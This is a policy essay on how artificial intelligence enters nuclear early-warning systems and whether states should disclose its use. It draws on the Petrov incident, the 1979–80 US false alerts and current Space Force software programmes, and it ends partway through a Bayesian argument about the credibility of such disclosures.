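# Disclosing How AI Is Used in Nuclear Early Warning: The Tradeoff Between Transparency and Security

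## How missile warning reaches a national leader and where AI enters

Nuclear early warning is the detection and tracking of missile launches by satellites and radars, so that a government can learn of an attack before the warheads land. It is the first part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and passes orders. Nuclear-armed states are modernising these systems, and the United States has begun to put artificial intelligence into the software that processes warning data. Rivals who know nothing about how it is used may fear that a software error or hidden automatic procedure will start a war. The transparency–security tradeoff arises because the details that would reassure them could also show them how to get an attack past the sensors.

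*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that NC3 in the United States comprises more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems. Much of it dates from the Cold War. China has a simpler and newer arrangement, while India and Pakistan keep theirs small and close to their political centres. The American system is by far the best documented. Its planners require that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, which Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the always/never rule.

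An early warning system can fail a president by raising a false alarm when no attack is under way, or by missing a real attack, which includes reporting it too late for anyone to act. Engineers can usually reduce one of these errors by making a detector more or less sensitive, but this increases the other. Reducing both requires better data or a better way of interpreting it, and the main attraction of machine learning here is the prospect of better interpretation.

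### From launch to decision

Suppose Russia fires a missile from a silo at the United States. The engines burn for three to five minutes, and infrared sensors can pick up the heat of the exhaust from orbits tens of thousands of kilometres away. Most of the American satellites with these sensors belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which Hays expects to give the first indication of a ballistic missile attack. The satellite sends a stream of bright points to the ground, where software links them into a track, a series of detections that seem to belong to one moving object. Operators then have to work out whether the object is a missile, because fires, gas flares and sunlight on cloud can also be bright in the infrared.

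When the engines cut out, the exhaust disappears and radar takes over. Large fixed radars at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in England cover the polar routes that a Russian missile would take. Others, at Cape Cod and at Beale Air Force Base in California, are positioned to detect missiles launched from submarines. A ground radar cannot detect an object below its horizon, so its confirmation arrives some minutes after the satellite report, but it is independent evidence. American practice is to require evidence from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles (dual phenomenology), because whatever causes a false alarm in a heat sensor is unlikely to return a radar echo from the same place. The rule is somewhat flexible, however, and Hays suggests that a SBIRS indication alone might be enough to wake the president.

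Attack assessment means judging whether a warning is real, what is attacking and what it threatens. Crews at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado make the first assessment. If they cannot dismiss the warning, a series of conference calls follows, which Hays describes as scripted and escalating. In the initial threat conference, participants review the sensor data. A missile attack conference brings in the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. If the president orders a strike, a final conference is held to oversee the order's transmission. Throughout, the participants rely on decision support, the tools that gather, rank or summarise information and options for commanders and leaders.

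Only the president can order a nuclear strike. A military aide who is always close by carries a briefcase with the war plans and secure communications, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card. The order then goes out to the forces as a short encrypted message over several radio and satellite links at once.

How many minutes does all this leave? Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack, and only a few for missiles from nearby submarines. The Pentagon does not publish a schedule for the steps in between. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades reconstructing the process, put the warning crews' share at about three minutes and the president's at perhaps six, with twelve as a generous upper figure. Those estimates and the physics of a 30-minute flight give roughly this timetable:

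| Step | Minutes after launch (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the exhaust | 1–2 |
| Warning crews make a first assessment | 2–5 |
| Conference calls begin | 5 onward |
| Radars confirm | around 10 |
| President hears the options and decides | 10–20 |
| Last chance for silo missiles to leave before impact | 20–25 |
| Warheads land | 25–30 |

If a submarine launches a missile from close to the coast, the whole timeline shrinks to about ten or fifteen minutes, and some steps have to overlap or be skipped. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar scope.

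The minutes matter because of launch on warning, a posture that allows retaliation after an attack is detected but before warheads land. Missiles in silos are fixed targets, so a president who waits may lose them. Submarines at sea can survive a first strike, which eases the pressure to launch quickly. Hays describes three American options: launch on warning, launch after the first detonations, or absorb the attack and respond later. War plans contain elements of all three, and Washington deliberately does not say which it would choose. A rival therefore has to consider that American warning data, and any software that processes it, could lead to a nuclear launch before any warhead has detonated.

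### The Petrov incident

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of an American missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest grade of reliability. Relations between the superpowers were very poor, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

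Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His job was to tell his superiors what the system had detected and whether he believed it, and he reported a malfunction. He later explained that he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not entirely trust the satellite system because it was new. The ground radars, which would have picked up real warheads some minutes later, also showed nothing. He admitted that at the time he had put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

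Investigators traced the fault to sunlight. High cloud over the United States had reflected the sun towards a satellite at an angle its designers had not allowed for, and the software classified the glints as exhaust plumes. The error passed the automatic checks and reached Petrov as a high-confidence report of five missiles rather than an odd pattern of light, and he had a few minutes to respond. Every warning system converts sensor readings into reports, and the software has its influence at that step. Petrov got the answer right by drawing on knowledge that was not in the computer, about how wars begin and how new equipment behaves.

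Petrov probably did not save the world single-handedly, though popular accounts often say he did. If he had reported a real attack, the report would have gone to more senior officers, who could also have waited for radar data, and nobody knows what they would have done. But they would have had less time than he did, and their own duty officer would already have endorsed the warning. The United States also had false alerts in 1979 and 1980, from different technical causes.

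An AI classifier whose training data included sun glints might have rejected all five tracks before Petrov heard a siren. One trained without such examples might have passed them on with a confidence score of 99 per cent, which is close to what the software did in 1983.

### What is in service and what is planned

The best-documented American project deals with almost exactly this problem. In 2022 a team at Space Systems Command, the acquisition arm of the US Space Force, won an internal competition with a proposal to use machine learning to reject false missile tracks, and Northrop Grumman went on to develop the software. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, put the budget at $5.4 million and reported that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every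 real event. Together these figures imply about five real events a month, which looks low for a period when Russia was firing missiles at Ukraine, so they may measure different things. The false alarms are false tracks inside the warning centre, and operators dismiss nearly all of them long before anyone considers calling the president.

The algorithms compare dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, with those of past real and false tracks. Sodders reports that, in a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 tracks, the method could cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page gives 70 per cent. At either rate, hundreds of false tracks would remain for each real one, but the operators' workload would fall substantially.

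The more important claim is that the filter discarded no real tracks, but Sodders does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the mix matched the operational ratio, there were only about 80, and a filter that gets 80 out of 80 right could still have a true miss rate of three or four per cent. The developers may well have included a higher share of real launches, which would make the result stronger. Random misses would not hide a large attack, since a filter that dropped three missiles in a hundred would still report the other 97. The danger is that the filter could miss many missiles at once because every missile in an attack is of a type, or on a path, that the training data did not cover. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman acknowledged in a January 2024 interview with C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, that when countries change their weapons or bring in new ones, the developers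 have to add them to the training scenarios.

It is also unclear what the filter does with a track it rejects. Sodders writes of reducing the false events that operators see, but Stengel described software that marks a track as doubtful and still presents it to the operator, who decides. The difference matters because a filter that removes tracks can cause a missed attack with no human involved. If the filter only labels them, the operator can overrule it, though an operator who has seen the label prove right thousands of times may stop checking carefully.

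There seems to be no public confirmation that the software entered service. The Space Force planned to accept it by March 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reported that operational use would start that year. Agahi's November 2026 overview, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still describes it as a project that Northrop was developing in 2024 and that could help operators if it succeeds. It is safest to describe the software as developed but of unknown status.

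The clearest case of fielded AI is FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), the new ground system for American missile-warning satellites. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted its second delivery, which included new software for processing the satellite data. Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent organisation, announced gains in speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack but did not mention AI. Three weeks later the developer, SciTec (2025), advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and credited the processing as a whole with making the system much more sensitive, so that it detects more and stealthier threats sooner. SciTec was describing its own product and did not specify which functions use machine learning. Greater sensitivity also has a drawback, since Stengel's case for the false-track filter was that more sensitive sensors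 produce more false tracks.

It is also unclear how closely this software is connected to nuclear decisions. Space Systems Command's release said the second delivery also went to a centre for "battlespace awareness", which suggests support for regional military operations. But the squadron's parent unit provides both strategic and regional warning, and SciTec presents FORGE as a system for all missile-warning missions. DefenseScoop reported that FORGE hardware and operating software from an earlier delivery are already in use at three warning squadrons.

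The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is, by contrast, only a plan. In September 2026 the unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for AI that would combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It wants results on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The Pentagon is also asking for a good deal of transparency for its own use. Each output should carry a confidence score, a record of where the data came from and reasoning that a user can inspect, and companies must give the government documentation on their models and training data.

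The project could affect nuclear decisions, although the notice does not mention nuclear weapons and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the project in the context of missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. Many American sensors and networks serve both conventional and nuclear missions, an overlap that Saltini and colleagues call the entanglement problem. A fused picture built for missile defence could therefore easily reach people who are assessing a nuclear attack. The Defense Innovation Unit also wants alerts that can feed three kinds of workflow: one in which an analyst takes part in each decision, one in which a person supervises and can step in, and one that is automated.

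The record on AI for decision support consists mostly of intentions. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, described AI as central to modernising NC3. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI integration alongside new NC3, missiles, bombers and submarines in a speech covered by Salem in *STRATCOM*.

Specialists disagree about how far AI has been integrated into NC3. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated, but part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with American nuclear weapons laboratories. Those partnerships concern research and risk evaluation, so they are weak evidence about warning systems. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. That view is credible because Shanahan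 is a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but the article appeared in the same month as the FORGE acceptance and before SciTec's announcement. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority than other uses of AI, with some progress in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity.

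Much of this disagreement is about where NC3 begins. The Pentagon's 2022 list of NC3 functions starts with detection, warning and attack characterisation. If NC3 includes the software that turns infrared data into tracks, it probably already uses AI, at least at the edge, but if it means the conference calls and launch orders, there is no public sign of AI yet. The need for formal approval may slow AI's spread. SBIRS went through a strict certification process for nuclear use under classified Pentagon rules. Hays regards it as an open question how to certify machine-learning tools that fuse data from many uncertified sensors.

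### What the public record leaves out

Governments that discuss the subject mostly promise that a human will make the decision on nuclear use, at the end of the warning chain. The known AI projects are near the beginning of the chain, so this promise reveals little about how AI affects the information that person receives. In 1983 a human also made the decision, but he had to judge a computer's report of five missiles.

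Shanahan warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of a crisis, particularly when it works in intelligence or conventional systems that feed the nuclear ones, and that they may have no time to ask once the crisis has begun. A foreign government is in a worse position, because it cannot tell from public sources whether the American false-track filter is running, whether it deletes tracks or labels them, or how it handles an unfamiliar missile. Public sources reveal even less about Russian or Chinese software, since nearly all of them cover American systems.

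Some of the answers might reassure a rival, but others would help its missile designers, and the Pentagon has already disclosed a little of the second kind. To get useful bids, the Defense Innovation Unit had to tell companies what was wrong with the existing tools. Anyone in Moscow or Beijing can now read that those tools have trouble distinguishing objects flying close together.

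## What a state could disclose, from a policy sentence to training data

A government that wanted to answer such questions would have to choose a disclosure level, meaning how much detail to reveal. Six levels cover the range, and an invented system shows how they differ.

Suppose a country has four infrared satellites and six radars that feed one warning centre. Software joins their detections into tracks, and a machine-learning classifier gives each track a score from 0 to 100, its estimate of the chance that the object is a ballistic missile. The officer who assesses attacks sees the score on screen. Tracks that score below 20 go to a second list, which the officer can open but seldom does. The software cannot order a launch; the officer reports to a commander, who decides whether to wake the country's leader.

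| Level | What the government would release |
|---|---|
| 1. Policy | "A human will make every decision to use nuclear weapons." |
| 2. Functions that use AI | "We use machine learning to score tracks from our warning sensors, and never to choose targets, recommend a response or send orders." |
| 3. Role of the human at each step | "An officer can open every track and reject any score, and the commander contacts the leader only after that officer reports an attack." |
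| 4. Architecture (sensors, links, order of processing) | "Four satellites and six radars feed one centre, where the classifier scores the satellite data first and the radar data separately." |
| 5. Measured performance | "In tests the classifier sent 4 of 2,000 real launches and 194,000 of 200,000 false tracks to the second list; the launches it misjudged all had short-burning engines." |
| 6. Model and data | "We are releasing the classifier, its code and every track we used to train and test it." |

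A rival learns from the policy sentence what the government has endorsed, but nothing about how it handles warning, since the sentence would be equally true if the country had no classifier. The list of functions shows that software affects what the officer believes about an attack. If the rival believes the list, it can also rule out some more alarming arrangements, but it still could not tell whether a low score makes a track disappear.

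The statement on the human role settles that point. A rival could conclude from it that a false alarm has to get past a person, and that a person can recover a real missile the classifier has marked down. However, the statement describes only what the officer may do, so it would still be true if the officer opened the second list once a month.

Disclosing the architecture matters partly because it shows whether the system scores satellite and radar data before or after combining them. With separate scores, the officer can check one against the other. If the classifier gave a single score for the combined data, a radar echo could raise that score, and the officer might then count the same echo again as confirmation. A rival who knows the order can judge whether the country has two independent sources of evidence. The rival also learns that everything passes through one building.

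Before relying on the performance figures, a rival would need to account for how rare real launches are. The classifier keeps 99.8 per cent of real launches on the main list and only 3 per cent of false tracks. But with 1,200 false tracks for each real one, the ratio Sodders reported for the US Space Force, 36 false tracks would stay on the main list for every launch.

The confidence figure has a similar problem. The tests used one real launch for every 100 false tracks. Suppose the developers tuned the classifier so that 90 per cent of the test tracks scoring 90 were real. A score of 90 then raised the odds that a track was real from 1:100 to 9:1, a factor of 900. In daily operation the starting odds are 1:1,200, so the same factor raises them only to 0.75:1, a probability of about 43 per cent. An officer who sees a 90 on an ordinary day should consider the track more likely false than real.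 A rival with the performance data could work this out and question whether the officers know it.

Up to this point, the rival depends on what the government chose to measure. With the model, it could run any flight path through the classifier and see the score, including paths the developers never tested. It would also have 2,000 records of real launches as the sensors detected them, which it could use to study the sensors even if it had no interest in the AI. It still could not be sure that the warning centre was running the released model. Developers may also replace a model soon after its release. SciTec, which develops the new American warning software, advertises that it continuously delivers enhancements into the operational system.

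### Disclosure, explainability, accountability and verification

Here, disclosure means that information reaches a rival government. It is easy to confuse with three other things that people also call transparency.

Explainability, the ability of a model's operators to understand why it produced a given output, is separate from disclosure to other states. The invented country could add a panel to the officer's screen showing that a track scored 90 because of its brightness and acceleration, and never tell anyone abroad that the classifier exists. Or it could publish the entire model and still leave both its own officer and the rival unable to explain the 90. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) call this difficulty the black-box problem in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, and cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar of cyberspace governance, who argues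 that opaque AI in systems such as nuclear control adds to doubts about those systems' decisions in an emergency.

Accountability to a legislature means that elected members can question the people responsible and withhold money from them. The defence ministry could show a committee the system's error rates in closed session, and the committee could insist on more training data for short-burning engines, without a rival learning of it. The executive branch can also examine a system thoroughly and publish nothing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command test such systems with tired or distracted operators and under simulated attack. The test data could be highly sensitive, and the proposal does not require the results to be released. A state can also disclose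 without accountability, for example if its diplomats describe the system's architecture to a rival in confidential talks but don't tell their own legislators.

In the United States the two overlap because Congress does much of its oversight in public. General Guillot, who commands NORAD, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee an unclassified statement about the command's duty to provide warning and attack assessment to the American and Canadian governments. *Missile Warning Satellites*, an audit by GAO, the congressional watchdog, includes diagrams of the warning and tracking process labeled "notional", so they may not show its exact design. Officials can also write two versions of a document. US Space Command's public list of technology needs ends with a note that a more detailed list exists at higher classification levels (Lockhart, 2025).

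Verification gives the rival evidence that does not depend on the government's word. All six of the invented releases could be false, and the Federation of American Scientists warns in its memo that countries may have no means of verifying human control of each other's nuclear weapons. Verification can also require very little disclosure. The country could let an inspector whom both sides trust watch an officer reject a track scored at 97. The inspector would be allowed to report only that the rejection worked. The rival would have checked one claim without learning the system's error rates or layout, but the result would apply only to the software running that day.

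### Where real documents fall on the scale

The scale measures what a state reveals about its use of AI, so a detailed account of a warning system can still rank low. The clearest example is a chapter of the US Nuclear Matters Handbook, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. In it the department divides the process into four steps:

- surveillance, in which sensors detect and report events;
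- correlation, which combines those reports with intelligence;
- warning, in which crews check automated displays by holding voice conferences with the sensor sites;
- assessment, which rests on sensor data and the judgement of NORAD's commander.

The chapter also names the main command posts. The department thus discloses the human role and part of the architecture for the warning system as a whole, but does not mention AI. It says it has translated NC3 requirements into "specific, measurable, and testable criteria", but does not give the values. If the invented country published an equivalent handbook, readers would not learn that a classifier operates somewhere between surveillance and correlation.

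Official statements about AI itself are mostly at the policy level. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Su and colleagues quote, promises to keep a person involved in every step essential to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover the warning software. But Su and colleagues find that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight, so a rival cannot tell whether scoring a track is one of them. Congress adopted a statement of policy for 2025 that seems narrower. The passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' memo protects the principle of requiring positive human actions in executing the president's decisions. A classifier that deleted warning tracks without human review would not violate that wording.

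A British answer from 2025 reveals even less about warning. When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in NC3, the Ministry of Defence replied that research was under way to understand and mitigate the risks of AI in sensitive applications. The reply does not show whether Britain uses AI in any NC3 function.

General Cotton went further in Strategic Command's 2025 statement to Congress. Saltini and colleagues report that he named three functions for AI: data collection and processing, information-sharing with allies, and decision support. These categories could cover most of the software in a command centre. NORAD has been more specific about Pathfinder, a program for monitoring North American airspace. In Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021), General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said that Pathfinder uses machine learning on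 data from many sensors that analysts would previously have left unexamined. In Host's *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort*, an Air Force spokesman added a little about the architecture, saying that the program takes in raw radar data and fuses it. VanHerck also disclosed a performance figure, though not an error rate. According to GovCIO Media's *AI Helps USNORTHCOM Mission with Rapid Distribution of Data*, the command had been filtering only 2 per cent of the available data from radars across Canada and Alaska, and Pathfinder takes in all of it.

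As these cases suggest, governments do not disclose information in the order of the scale. The headline test result for the Space Force's false-track filter, which belongs at the performance level, is public. Yet it is still unclear what happens to a rejected track, which is a much more basic fact about the human role.

Budget papers give detailed information about sensors. The Pentagon requested about $40.7 billion for Space Force research and development in 2027, twice the previous year's total. Breaking Defense (2026) found $6.4 billion in the request for three missile-warning and tracking satellite programmes, two of which are named after medium and low Earth orbit. ExecutiveBiz reports that the third will have three satellites in geosynchronous orbit and two in elliptical orbits covering the northern polar region, and that the new budget drops deployment funding for two satellites. A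 rival can learn a lot about future coverage from these details, but it will struggle to find a classifier because the budget lines are organised by satellites and ground systems.

Contractors have different incentives. SciTec, not the Space Force, made the most direct public statement that the fielded American warning software uses machine learning. Ten days earlier, SciTec had announced plans to sell itself to Firefly Aerospace, which gave it an extra reason to sound advanced. A rival can also learn less from a company's claim than it seems, because "AI" in a press release might mean a large neural network or a modest statistical filter.

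No nuclear-armed state appears to have released a warning model or its training data. But Space Systems Command says the framework beneath the new American software uses free and open-source components, so outsiders can read some of the code. Those components are probably general-purpose, and nothing suggests that they include the software that identifies missiles.

### What separate public facts add up to

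American secrecy rules recognise that harmless facts can become sensitive in combination. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, officials could classify a compilation of unclassified items if it revealed an additional connection that itself deserved protection. The American Society of Access Professionals (2019), whose members handle requests for government records, teaches this as the "Compilation/Mosaic Theory". The rule works best when one office holds all the pieces. For missile warning, several offices and companies released them over seven years:

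- In the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), officials described the primary mission of the next satellites as initial warning of a ballistic missile attack on the United States, its deployed forces and its allies. They named FORGE as part of the ground system.
- GovConWire's *Raytheon Helps Air Force Build IR Satellite Data Processing Tech* (2020) reported that the Air Force would use the $197 million FORGE framework primarily to send missile alerts to the Defense Department and the National Command Authority, a term for the president and the defence secretary.
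- SciTec's 2022 contract, worth $272 million, covers both the algorithms and the graphical interfaces, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *SciTec Wins $272M Contract to Support Space Force Missile-Warning Mission*.
- In 2025 Space Systems Command announced that SciTec's processing software runs inside the framework and that a warning squadron has accepted it. It also awarded SciTec a $259 million contract to enhance the framework.
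- SciTec then advertised the AI.

Together, these facts suggest that machine learning helps to shape the infrared evidence behind a missile alert to the president, and that one company builds both the detection software and the screens on which crews read the results. None of the five items contains that conclusion on its own. It discloses more than a list of functions would, because it shows where the AI sits in the architecture, ahead of the people who assess an attack. It also strengthens the link between FORGE and nuclear decisions, which the 2025 announcements left vague. The weakest evidence is GovConWire's report, which described plans for a prototype five years before the squadron accepted SciTec's software.

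The compiled information has large gaps. It omits the score at which the software drops a track, if it drops any, and the error rates of the version in service.

Combining facts can also lead an analyst to a confident but false conclusion. Pathfinder monitors airspace, and GovCIO Media describes its purpose as defence against cruise missiles, which are a different problem from warheads arriving through space. But because NORAD both runs Pathfinder and assesses missile attacks, a hurried analyst might wrongly conclude that AI already fuses all the radar data behind an American nuclear warning. Saltini and colleagues are more careful. They assume that warning systems will use AI to fuse sensor data and reduce false positives, but state that they base this on official hints and outside research.

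The method works better on hardware. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, written by an outside analyst, reports that after the Soviet collapse several warning radars stood outside Russian territory and most of the warning satellites were at or near the end of their working lives. Anyone with a map could start to infer where coverage was thin, and so learn about the system's performance without needing Moscow to publish an error rate. Large radars are hard to hide, and other countries can track satellites. A classifier has no comparable outward sign, and its owner can replace it without any visible change.

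So, at least for the United States, scattered facts together reveal a deeper level of detail than any one of them does, but for AI they reveal little beyond a rough version of the architecture. Washington would therefore tell a diligent rival little by confirming that machine learning processes its infrared data, and a good deal more by explaining what happens to a track with a low score.

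## Whether disclosure would reassure a rival

Explaining what happens to a low-scoring track would cost Washington something, so it needs to expect a benefit. The benefit that advocates of disclosure usually have in mind is reassurance, a fall in a rival's fear that a state will attack, or will launch by mistake, brought about by what the rival learns. Their argument has four premises:

1. Rivals fear that a state has hidden automation in its nuclear forces, or that its warning system will make an error.
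2. The disclosed information bears on that fear.
3. The rival believes it.
4. Believing it, the rival acts more safely, for example by keeping fewer forces on alert or by waiting longer before it treats an ambiguous radar track as an attack.

The argument fails if any of these assumptions is false, and by then the state has already disclosed the information. The first two face a useful test in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when American computers wrongly reported Soviet attacks and Moscow found out.

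### The false alerts

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Staff had been testing software that simulated such an attack, and the test data had somehow got into the live warning display. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

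*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes Defence Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Carter. Officers noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, although the display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. They judged the attack false in under six minutes, and Brown found the episode reassuring overall. But the National Security Archive also reports that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's account.

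The next serious alert began at about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States and, 18 seconds later, 200. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the next half-hour in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected a launch, the display cleared and the crews shut the engines down. Then 2,020 intercontinental missiles appeared on the SAC display. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles and later 220 intercontinental ones, all of which had supposedly landed already. The duty officer there still escalated to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the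 first false reading.

Three days later the false alert happened again while engineers were running the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. In the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that a program installed to recognise a repeat of the error had not done so immediately.

Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly checked its lines to the other command posts by sending them a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of what they were transmitting. The explanation was good, but as Podvig points out, it does not quite account for a display of 9,000 missiles during a six-second glitch on 28 May. Brown also told Carter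 that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### What Moscow asked and what Washington answered

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a private message about the November alert. His ambassador delivered it on 13 November, according to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's evening report to the president (1979). Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow it. Reportedly, nobody had told Carter or the defence secretary, which Brezhnev thought made matters worse.

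That last detail came from American sources, who told the New York Times that the warning was not urgent enough to bother senior officials. They evidently meant this to be reassuring, but Brezhnev concluded that the world could reach the edge of a precipice without the president's knowledge.

The detail may also have been misleading. Robert Gates, later the CIA director, recalled in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by phone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were coming, and was a minute from calling the president when he learned it was a false alarm. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to the November alert, while the Arms Control Association puts it on 3 June 1980. If the call came in November, a very senior official knew about that alert at the time.

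American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev was really worried. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, William Odom advised Brzezinski, his superior, that the message was the start of a propaganda campaign. NATO was to decide in December whether to put new nuclear missiles in Europe, and the Soviet news agency had already repeated Brezhnev's line in public. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, took the opposite view in a State Department memo (1979). He asked whether Americans wouldn't be concerned if they learned of a similar alert on the Soviet side. He added that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. In a draft reply to Brezhnev, Shulman called the concern understandable, said the press accounts were incomplete and agreed that there should be no such errors.

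Washington sent a harsher reply, but briefed its NATO allies first. The State Department's cable *TNF* (1979) described the test data and the six minutes it took to resolve the alarm, but gave a wrong reason for the fighters' take-off. On 4 December, a mid-level official handed the Soviet embassy the reply, which called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Two weeks later, the Soviets answered that they had written out of "profound and natural concern", not to start a polemic. When they raised the June alerts the following summer, the new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, told their ambassador that human judgement removed any danger of war.

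A much fuller explanation came out in October 1980, addressed to Congress rather than to Moscow. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, published the cause of the June alerts, the repairs and a diagram of how the warning system fitted together. They also prepared a classified version, which was not for printing. The public one included these counts:

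| Conferences called | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, about events that posed no threat | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| About a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |

Only four alerts in those 18 months reached the threat assessment stage. The causes were an old rocket body falling out of orbit, the simulated attack, a Soviet training launch that produced an unusual track, and the chip. None went to the final stage, which would have brought in the president. But they felt more alarming at the time than they sound here. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, which apparently concerns the rocket body alert, Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

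### Whether the information met the fear

Brezhnev's message is good evidence that a rival can fear error. He may also have wanted to influence the NATO vote, but Shulman, who had little reason to flatter him, thought the worry was natural. The message does not show fear of hidden automation. Brezhnev complained that people had made the decisions, whatever the computer had done.

Muskie's assurance about human judgement therefore did not address Brezhnev's stated fear that people would act on a false report or fail to tell their leaders. The June alerts suggest that this fear had some basis. Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had caught the machine's mistake and that the country had never been close to launching. Podvig is less impressed, because the operators gave weight to a screen of random numbers even though they could see that no sensor had detected an attack. He asks what would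 have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD did not know how the software had reached its assessment.

The Senate report came closer to answering Brezhnev's question about the mechanism. A reader in Moscow could learn what had broken, how the repairs worked, and that SAC's duty officer would now normally check NORAD's data against data from the sensors before alerting the bombers. A similar account would be harder to write for AI, because a classifier's mistakes may not have an explanation as simple as a faulty chip turning zeros into twos.

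It is unclear how Soviet officials read the report, and its counts could have either reassured or alarmed them. No alert had gone as far as the president's conference, but possible threats arose about every two and a half days in early 1980, compared with every five days in 1979. Soviet fears did not subside afterwards. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech by the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, which shows that from 1981 the agency's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. In 1983 some senior officials feared a Western first strike. However, an honest description of a faulty chip does not address the fear of a deliberate attack. The episode also provides no comparison case in which Washington sent Moscow the plain reply that Shulman wanted.

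The Soviet Union did not reciprocate either. Podvig (2025) reports that documentary evidence on accidents is virtually nonexistent and that most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

### How far a rival should believe it

Odom discounted Brezhnev's message because he thought the Soviets would have sent it whether or not they were worried. A rival can apply the same reasoning to a statement about AI and use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount it.

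Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has secretly automated part of its decision to launch. The state then declares that humans make every such decision. The rival assumes that a state with no hidden automation would always say this, and that a state with it would say so 80 per cent of the time. The chance of hidden automation, given the statement, is

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 1.00) = 0.24 / 0.94, or about 26 per cent.

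The statement has barely changed the rival's mind. Now suppose that, instead of making a statement, the state submits to a technical check that an automating state would pass only 10 per cent of the time and an innocent one would always pass. After a pass, the chance is 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4 per cent. What matters is how much likelier the evidence is from an innocent state than from a guilty one, and the result can go the wrong way:

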